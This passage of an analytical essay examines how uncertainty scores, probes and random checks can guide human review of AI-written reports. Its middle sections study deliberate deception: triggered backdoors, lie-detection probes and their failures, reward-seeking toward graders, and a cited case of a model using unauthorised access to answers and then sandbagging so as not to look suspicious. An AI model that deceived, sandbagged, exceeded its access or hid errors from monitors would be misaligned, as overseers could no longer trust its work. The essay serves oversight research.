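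One group saw the answers without any sign of uncertainty. A second saw each word shaded red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities. A third saw a diagram of the model's argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw one score for the whole answer. The model wrote the scores shown to the third and fourth groups.

| | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
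|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same whether the model was right or wrong, so the shading didn't help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy stayed about the same.

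If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same shift toward agreeing with it would have raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points, because agreeing would usually have been correct. But a reviewer's job is to find the other 10%, and agreeing more often makes those errors harder to catch. People may have agreed more because most words in an answer have little or no shading, which they may take as reassurance.

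The scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they led people to check less outside the tool. Web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25 per question, and link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32. The size of the second drop is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers, 0.12 and 0.20, don't average to 0.32. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking.

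The groups saw different displays, but their scores also came from different sources, so the study can't show that the level of detail caused these effects. The task also differed from a review because participants decided whether to accept one short answer on a subject they didn't know, while a reviewer looks for wrong passages in a long text and often knows the field. The study is good evidence that displaying token probabilities can increase trust without improving judgment, but weaker evidence about what an expert would do.

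### A ranked list of specific doubts

When a word is highlighted in red, a reviewer can't tell from the highlight alone whether the problem is its spelling, its meaning or its connection to the rest of the sentence. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lists specific doubts instead. If an answer describes someone's early career at a law firm in San Francisco, the tool might list the city and the employer as separate doubts. It ranks the doubts and shows an explanation and a suggested check for each.

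The ranking comes from a calibrator, a small statistical model that turns token probabilities into an estimated chance that a word, sentence or longer passage is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x + g))

priority = 1 − P(correct)

Here x is a list of six measurements, w holds their weights, b is a constant, and g depends on whether the target is a word or phrase, a sentence, or a longer passage. The measurements are the target's length in tokens, its length in characters, the highest uncertainty of any token in it, that token's percentile rank, the average percentile rank, and the average margin between the two most likely candidates.

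Mei and colleagues fitted the calibrator to targets from 120 answers by the open model Qwen3-8B and tested it on 30 more. GPT-5.4 labelled all the targets with the help of web searches. The AUROC was 0.73 overall, 0.72 for words and phrases, 0.65 for sentences and 0.75 for longer passages. The overall figure is probably higher because error rates differed between the types. In the test, 47% of the longer passages were wrong, compared with 14% of the words and phrases.

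To test the tool, the researchers asked 18 people to imagine preparing background material for a teammate. Each person reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make up to five checks per answer, either by looking something up in Wikipedia or by asking a model.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
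| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time for the whole task, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |

U-Lens almost eliminated wasted checks. The difference in correct judgments wasn't statistically significant, but people who use more of their checks on errors should find more errors, even if they don't judge passages more accurately. If participants were equally accurate on right and wrong passages, they identified about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels.

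Reviewers also had trouble recognising errors after finding the right passage. With U-Lens, about 97% of the checked passages contained an error, so marking every one as wrong would have been about 97% accurate. Reviewers were right 72.5% of the time, even though they looked things up. Some of this gap may come from cautious reviewers who recorded a claim as impossible to verify.

The study doesn't show how much the token probabilities contributed, because both displays used the same calibrator and nobody worked without scores. The two conditions also differed in more than how they displayed the scores. The labels covered only whole sentences, where the calibrator was weakest, while U-Lens also scored words and longer passages, used a language model to find conflicting statements, and added explanations.

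Those additions may explain much of the result. When about a fifth of the targets are wrong, people guided only by a score with an AUROC of 0.73 would not normally find errors in 97% of their checks. The study was also small, and its averages for wasted checks are possible only if they come from 16 of the 18 participants. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer gains more from a short list of checkable questions than from coloured sentences.

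A language model's explanation can make a false claim persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims using either passages from a search system or a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing the passages and the explanation together was no better than showing the passages alone. A review tool could therefore use a model to write the question and give the reviewer a source passage to answer it.

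### Errors in unmarked text

Highlighting some passages may draw people's attention away from others. One U-Lens participant admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said they would never verify an unmarked sentence. Six of the 18 participants worried that following the tool's suggestions broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer. Several programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study took the lack of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

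Not everyone reacted this way. One U-Lens participant said they put extra effort, when they had time, into checking whether the tool had left out anything important. Thirteen said it had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search or judgment. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. In the code study, people mostly resisted the false alarms. Missed problems are the greater danger in a review, because a large share of errors may be in unmarked text.

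The user studies contain little direct evidence on whether highlights make people careless, and the numbers are too small to show whether they do. In the program with the stray "0", deleting it left another fault that the tests didn't cover. Three of nine programmers with the edit model's highlights submitted the program with that fault, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven without highlights. In the translation study, the trained detector left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators corrected these 36% of the time with the detector and 39% of the time without highlights. For one of the three, an addition to the text, the rates were 50% and 100%.

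Radiology has much better evidence, because hospitals have used software to mark suspicious areas on breast X-rays since the late 1990s. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Half the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers, who saw the same cases without the software, found more of the cancers. The gap was widest for the cancers the software had got wrong.

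In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of untrained volunteers as they looked for a target hidden in visual noise. Software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. The marks improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than similar targets when there were no marks. They also looked at less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify objects rather than locate them. These marks gave no benefit, but they didn't significantly reduce the detection of unmarked targets either.

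In everyday practice, the benefits and drawbacks seem to have roughly cancelled out. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 screening examinations. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Those who worked both ways detected a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used it. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the examinations may have contributed.

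### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Sorting text by risk also makes errors rarer in the unflagged part. In the earlier example of a report with 1,000 spans, 7.5% of all spans were wrong, but only 5% of the unflagged ones were. If people become less alert as errors become rarer, they will miss a larger share of the errors in the unflagged text, even if they read all of it.

Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, somewhat like baggage screeners. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

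Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

This is also a reason to interpret the user studies cautiously. Half of the medical answers were wrong and every program contained faults, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Reviewers of a mostly correct report may well catch a smaller share of its errors.

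### How well the radiology evidence applies to text

Reading "The canal opened in 1867" closely won't reveal that the date is wrong unless the reader knows the right date or looks it up. This differs from radiology, where looking at the right spot can be enough to find a tumour. Someone who skims an unhighlighted date may therefore lose little, because they probably wouldn't have checked it anyway.

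An attentive reader can catch other errors just by reading, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence or a contradiction between page 2 and page 30. Finding these requires continuous reading, which some U-Lens participants said they gave up. Token scores are also poor at detecting such errors, so the highlights may not mark them, and a reviewer who reads only the marked passages could miss them. The radiology results seem a reasonable warning for this kind of error.

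How much harm this does depends on how good the score is. Suppose a report contains 100 errors, of which surprisal marks 30 and a trained probe marks 72, as in Obeso and colleagues' results for names and dates. At the rates from the translation study, a reviewer who reads the whole report without highlights recognises 44% of the errors, and a reviewer with highlights recognises 60% of the marked ones. The table shows how many errors the reviewer with highlights finds in total, depending on how much attention they give the unmarked text.

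| Share of unmarked errors the reviewer recognises | Total found with surprisal | Total found with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (reads as carefully as before) | 49 | 56 |
| 30% (reads less carefully) | 39 | 52 |
| 0% (skips unmarked text) | 18 | 43 |

The reviewer without highlights finds 44 errors. A reviewer with surprisal highlights finds fewer than that once recognition in unmarked text falls below 37%, a modest drop from 44%. With the probe, a reviewer could skip the unmarked text entirely and still find almost as many errors as by reading everything. People's neglect of unmarked text is therefore mainly a problem for weak scores, which include most of the scores that need no training.

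### The case for highlights

That comparison assumes the reviewer would otherwise read the whole report. Radiologists always look at the whole image, and professional translators read every sentence, but someone with an afternoon for several hundred claims can't check them all. If the reviewer has time to check only 11% of the names and dates, they would find about 18 errors by checking the ones surprisal flags and about 7 by choosing at random, assuming the same recognition rate. Even a weak score helps in this case, because highlights can't make the reviewer neglect text they were never going to read.

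Results from older software may also understate how well better tools work. In 2023, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported early results from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 80,000 women. The software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images. Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings than under the usual practice of two readers per examination, and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial supports using scores to direct extra attention but doesn't show that people can safely ignore low-scoring material.

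Reviewers could get some of the same protection by reading the text once before turning the highlights on. Radiologists used early mammography software this way, examining the images first and only then looking at the marks. The marks then can't narrow the reader's attention during the first reading, but they can still point to what the reader overlooked. Reading everything first gives up most of the time that highlights are supposed to save, so it suits a two-page contract better than a forty-page report. For longer texts, a team could at least check random unmarked passages to estimate how many errors its reviewers miss.

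## Could a model that means to mislead keep its errors in confident text?

The errors discussed so far have been honest mistakes. A model might also write a false statement when it has the information to write a true one. Its instructions might call for this, the situation might put pressure on it, or training might have given it an aim that its users don't share.

Surprisal probably wouldn't mark a deliberate error that the model states confidently. It measures how unexpected a token was to the scoring model. If the model that wrote the text also scores it, a token it was confident about writing gets low surprisal, whether the statement is true or false. A model that is unsure when the Suez Canal opened might give "1867" a probability of 0.4, which is 1.3 bits of surprisal. A model set on stating that wrong year might give it a probability of 0.99, or 0.01 bits. *Epistemic Observability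 in Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for entropy, which measures a model's confidence in what it generates, not factual truth.

The argument has a gap, though, because a model could intend to mislead the reader about a year without having settled on which wrong year to give. If it gave four wrong years a probability of 0.25 each, the one it wrote would have 2 bits of surprisal, and repeated samples would contradict each other. The argument is strongest when something earlier, such as an instruction or the model's own reasoning, has fixed the false answer. It is also strong when there is only one false version, as with statements about whether a test passed.

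### When a second model would notice

A second model that scores the report doesn't have the writing model's private instructions or reasoning. The table gives invented probabilities for the word "1867" in four situations.

| Situation | Writing model: probability, surprisal | Second model: probability, surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The writing model is unsure, and the second model knows the date | 0.40, 1.3 bits | 0.01, 6.6 bits |
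| The error is deliberate, and the second model knows the date | 0.99, 0.01 bits | 0.01, 6.6 bits |
| The error is deliberate, and the second model doesn't know the date | 0.99, 0.01 bits | 0.20, 2.3 bits |
| The error is deliberate, and an earlier page has already stated it | 0.99, 0.01 bits | 0.95, 0.07 bits |

The method works best in the case shown in the second row. A second model may even catch deliberate errors more easily than honest ones. Two models can make the same honest mistake, but a deliberate error implies that the writing model had the right answer. If that answer came from widely published text, another capable model probably has it too.

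In the third row, the second model spreads its probability over five years. "1867" therefore gets a high surprisal score, but the correct year would score just as high, so the score can't separate a false report from a true one. In the last row, the second model gives the false year a high probability because that year has already appeared. A copy of the writing model with the same aim might also give it a high probability.

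Some false statements concern things that no other model could have learned. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) separates contextual falsehoods, which contradict evidence in the transcript, from introspective ones, which only further knowledge of the model can expose. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed when its log shows two failures, a second model that has the log should assign "passed" a high surprisal. But two models could deny having a hidden goal in the same words, one truthfully and one falsely, and a third model given the same text in both cases would assign both denials the same surprisal.

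### Token probabilities of deceptive answers

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a direct test. It tested three open models on scenarios with conflicting incentives or outside pressure, in areas such as health care and economics, and on questions from an honesty benchmark. When the models got neutral instructions, which didn't ask for anything false, another model judged 8% to 57% of their responses deceptive, depending on the model tested and the benchmark.

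The researchers then tested how well several scores ranked the deceptive responses above the others, including the average probability of the response's tokens and the model's own rating of how likely its answer was to be true. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two benchmarks for Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Average token probability was a weaker signal for both models. For the third model, GPT-OSS-20B, average token probability ranked the responses better than the ratings did on one benchmark, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses.

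This is weak evidence about individual passages. The average covered the model's reasoning and ratings as well as its answer, so one false year would hardly have changed it. The planted errors in the translation and code studies don't settle the question either, because the scoring models hadn't chosen those errors. No published experiment seems to rank the passages of a deliberately misleading text by surprisal, so the conclusion that intended errors would go unmarked rests on the argument.

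The ratings are the more practical finding because they don't require token probabilities. When the researchers showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions, the models gave the deceptive ones average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 and the others 0.77 to 0.81. Stated confidence did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' test on ordinary factual claims. That difference makes sense, since a model needs the correct information to detect an error, and it may have that information when the error was deliberate.

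Asking a model to rate its own answers fails when training has changed which answer it treats as true. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. It is debatable whether such models are lying, but they misinform readers just as much. Two models with the woman's-name trigger gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, a Qwen model, neither the ratings nor token probability did much better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

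### Probes for deception

A model's intent to mislead might show in its hidden states even when it doesn't show in its output probabilities. The best-known test of this is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its method and reports a replication. The training data paired the beginnings of factual statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. A linear probe learned to predict which instruction was given, using the hidden states at one layer. The score for a new response was the average of the probe's scores over the response's tokens.

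Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a whole response by averaging its token scores. After they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect how the probe ranks responses.

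It is harder to tell whether probes trained on instructed lies can detect lies that come from a model's training. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. For example, one kind of model assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that just repeats a trained denial might not be lying.

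The next table compares three detectors on instructed lies and on these trained denials. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained denials | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
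| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was wrong for these answers. The lies still tended to score higher than the honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Some of that difference could reflect subject matter, because the lies and the honest answers were replies to questions on different topics.

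A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief.

One of the trained models invented academic citations when it answered questions about AI safety, which is very close to what a report's reviewer would fear. But the test scored the model's denial when asked whether it fabricated citations. It didn't measure whether a probe would flag the invented citations themselves.

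Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with larger probes and more varied training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and their largest probe reads six layers across all the tokens of the final exchange. It can also score a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" by comparing the hidden states when the answer is "Yes" with those when it is "No".

In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them did have it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Cooney and colleagues' probes had done poorly in this setting, although these figures come from a single pair of models.

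The probe also detected AI agents pursuing a hidden task, with an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The agents had been told to pursue the hidden task, so the result may not apply to aims that a model acquires in training.

The training data are also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include reasoning. Other researchers have found that probes transfer poorly. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than guessing on other kinds. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes confused falsehood with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations.

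Even a reliable probe of this kind would miss a report that misleads through a selection of true facts, because Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect statements that the model takes to be false. They also gave one score to each response or agent action. Ranking the claims in a forty-page report would require a score for each claim, which they didn't test.

Reviewers who use a commercial service usually can't run such a probe on the writing model. Running it on another model, as Obeso and colleagues did with their probes for factual errors, is less useful here. The other model's hidden states may reveal that a date is wrong, but they can't directly show whether the writing model had the right one.

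### How training could select for unflagged errors

Errors can also collect in confident text without intent to mislead. Suppose a company compares two versions of a model by counting the errors reviewers correct in each report. The reviewers read only the flagged passages and correct every error in them.

| | Errors in the report | Flagged and corrected | Left in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
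| Version B | 12 | 2 | 10 |

Version B appears to make a third as many errors, so the company keeps it, but its finished reports contain 10 errors instead of 4. If the company repeats this choice with each new version, confident errors could become more common even though no version had a plan to hide them.

Reinforcement learning could have the same effect within a single training run if it rewarded outputs for having few flags. Some outputs have few flags because they are correct, so the number of errors might fall too. But a confident false claim would get the same reward as a confident true one, so the reward wouldn't correct it. A company could reduce this problem by basing the reward on checks that don't depend on the flags, such as random ones. None of these studies trained a model to avoid surprisal flags, so the size of the effect is unknown.

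Beyond simple selection, a model may learn to act on what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of documents. One set claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other claimed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often they broke it at two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

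| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. If a model like this learned that its grader preferred reports with few flags, it might well do whatever kept flags away, including wording doubtful claims confidently.

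That last step is an extrapolation. The experiment tested promises and code rather than factual reports, and it used versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to follow the grader rose on some of the tasks tested, but not equally on all. Still, the experiment is good evidence that continued training can make a model more responsive to its grader. This is a reason not to use the same score both as a training reward and as a guide for reviewers.

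### How serious the concern is for current models

Models sometimes produce wrong work on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the right answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". We can't estimate how often this happens from a single case, or from Asad and colleagues' rates of 8% to 57%, since their scenarios put models under unusual pressure.

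Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers much more serious harm. It argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across many situations. It also concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does poor work across many tasks. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment limited to certain situations is harder to find than expected.

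METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

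The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that there were no redactions and that its conclusions didn't change.

Small deliberate errors could be fairly common even if the risk of catastrophe is low. In most reports by current models, honest mistakes are probably still the larger problem, and ranking passages by surprisal can help find some of them. But low surprisal shouldn't count as evidence that a passage is true when the model that wrote it might have a reason to mislead, such as when it reports on its own work or assesses the safety of a related model. METR's reassurance is also temporary, because it depends mainly on what the models can't yet do.

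## How should a limited number of checks be spent?

A ranking by surprisal tries to put the likeliest errors first. A reviewer with little time also has to consider how much harm an error would do, whether they would notice it, and how long the check would take. One formula combines all four:

value of a check = (chance that the claim is wrong × harm if it is × chance that the reviewer notices) / time

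Suppose a report on a drug contains the two passages below. The numbers are invented, and harm is measured on a scale where a misleading adjective counts as 1.

| Passage | Surprisal (bits) | Chance it is wrong | Harm | Chance of noticing | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The usual dose is **50 mg**" | 0.03 | 2% | 100 | 90% | 2 | 0.90 |
| "The trial had **striking** results" | 5 | 20% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.10 |

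The reviewer should check the dose before the adjective, even though the adjective is ten times as likely to be wrong, because a wrong dose could injure someone.

This formula multiplies the probabilities by other numbers, so they have to be roughly right, not just ranked well. If an overconfident model put the chance of a wrong dose at 0.1%, the value of checking the dose would fall to 0.045 and the adjective would be checked first. A team can guard against this by measuring how often confident claims are wrong and using that rate as the minimum probability.

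The formula, apart from its harm term, comes from search theory. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher looking for an object in one of several boxes, where each search takes a known time and may miss the object. The searcher finds the object fastest, on average, by always opening the box with the highest chance of success per minute. A failed search lowers that box's chance. If a claim has a 30% chance of being wrong and a reviewer who notices 60% of errors finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70), or 15%. The next minute is then better spent on an unchecked claim with a 20% chance of being wrong than on a second look at the first claim.

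*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough time to review 144. The formula replaced the chance of noticing an error with how easily someone could correct it using the available evidence. Almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by value, but about 102 of those selected by value had a clear correction, compared with 43 of those selected by risk.

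The value ranking left 67% of the severity-weighted errors unreviewed, compared with 55% for ranking by risk alone, and it skipped every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. A reviewer can delete or qualify such a claim without knowing the exact correction, so the chance that a reviewer will notice an error seems a better factor for ranking answers than how easy the error is to repair. The test used artificial errors and weights that the researchers chose by hand, and no people reviewed the answers.

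Software engineers who predict defects have long divided the risk of a defect by the effort of inspection. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) describes a common measure that ranks files by the probability of a bug divided by the file's size. A 50-line file with a 10% chance of a bug ranks above a 400-line file with a 40% chance, because its probability of a bug per line is twice as high. The same work recommends limiting the number of separate files that people inspect. A reviewer of a report has a similar reason to group checks, since ten claims from one source document take less time to check than ten claims from ten documents.

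### What 40 checks can find

Suppose a report has 400 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 40. For simplicity, assume every error does equal harm and every check takes equal time. Checking 40 claims at random finds 40 × 20/400 = 2 errors on average.

To work out what a ranking finds, assume that the scores of right claims follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of wrong claims follow the same curve shifted up by d. The difference between a random wrong score and a random right one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

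AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. The reviewer checks every claim with a score above a cutoff c, which has to satisfy

380 × [1 − Φ(c)] + 20 × [1 − Φ(c − d)] = 40

The two terms are the number of right claims checked and the number of wrong claims checked. For an AUROC of 0.76, d is 1.00 and the cutoff c is 1.36. About 8.6% of the right claims and 36% of the wrong ones score above the cutoff, so people check 33 right claims and 7 wrong ones.

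| AUROC | d | c | Errors among the 40 claims | Errors found if the reviewer notices 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 0 | 1.28 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 1.46 | 12.7 | 7.6 |

The value 0.61 matches token probability on GPT-4o's code, 0.76 matches the small probe on the same code, and 0.90 matches the best probe on names and dates in long answers. A reviewer who notices 60% of errors finds about as many with the best ranking as a perfect reviewer finds with a ranking of 0.76. Training reviewers, or giving them the sources they need, may therefore help as much as improving the score.

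The formula assumes normal curves of equal width, which fit at least one real case. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three open models answer numerical questions about company filings and compared ways of choosing answers for review. For Qwen3-8B, which got 30% of the answers wrong, a probe had an AUROC of 0.79. The formula predicts that reviewing the top 20% of answers would catch 43% of the errors, and the actual figure was 45%. The probe scored whole answers, however. Raw surprisal may catch fewer errors at the top of a list than the formula predicts from its AUROC, because a few unusual but harmless words can take up many of the checks.

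The first items on the list also affect whether people keep using it. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) counts the clean lines ranked before the first faulty one, because developers may give up on a tool after too many false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.61, only one in eleven of the 40 claims is wrong, so a reviewer could easily check ten sound claims before finding an error.

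### Why some checks should be random

If a reviewer uses all 40 checks on the highest-ranked claims, they learn nothing about the other 360. With an AUROC of 0.76, about 13 errors remain among them. Checking some of these claims at random helps estimate how many errors the ranking tends to miss.

Random checks are also just as likely to catch an error when the text looks confident. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, reviewing the 20% of answers that the model rated least likely to be true caught only 7% of the confident errors, while reviewing a random 20% would have caught 20% of them.

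The same property protects against errors that a model deliberately places in confident text. In the simplest version of Lidbetter's search problem, where all the boxes are equal, the searcher's best defence against someone who chooses the hiding place is to open the boxes in random order.

In the example, choosing 10 of the 40 checks at random finds slightly fewer errors than using all 40 on the top-ranked claims. With an AUROC of 0.76, the top 30 claims contain 6.0 errors, and 10 random checks of the rest find another 0.4 on average. The total of 6.4 is 0.8 less than the 7.2 found by checking the top 40. With an AUROC of 0.61, the difference is about 0.3.

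### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come up clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n version, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The table applies it to the 360 unflagged claims. The last column uses the exact calculation for a report of this size, which gives slightly lower limits because the reviewer never checks the same claim twice.

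| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate (3/n) | Errors that could still remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | n is too small for the rule | 92 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 24 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3 |

A team that finds no errors in ten checks learns almost nothing about a single report, but it can pool checks across similar reports. Ten random checks of unflagged text in each of 30 reports make 300, and if the team found no errors in any of them, the average error rate in that text would probably be below 1%. The team would have to start the count again after changing the writing model or the kind of report.

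These limits assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n, so after 40 checks with no errors found, the limit on the error rate is 12.5%.

A low error rate is also much easier to establish than the absence of errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a text that is equally likely to contain no errors or a fixed small number. They calculate the probability that it has none after a random sample comes up clean:

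P(no errors | clean sample) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q)

Here q is the chance that the sample misses every error. If a text has either no errors or two, 40 clean checks raise the probability that it has none from 50% to 80% when it contains 80 claims, but only to 55% when it contains 400. Reaching 90% would take 53 checks in the shorter text and 267 in the longer one. Adding true but unimportant claims therefore makes a flawed report more likely to pass and makes a pass less informative. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the text.

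### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents, and people read down the list and eventually stop. An elusion test then uses a random sample of the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share of them that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to "an odd fixation" on that sample size.

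An elusion test samples only the unread documents, so it doesn't detect reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of legal document specialists, gives an example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. The elusion test suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Samples from the other two groups show that 25,000 of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant. The true recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

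That example is invented, but ACEDS also cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test estimated recall at 100%, while an expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how others had classified it, estimated it at 64%. Courts in two large American cases have rejected plans to rely on elusion tests alone and required samples from all three groups. The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

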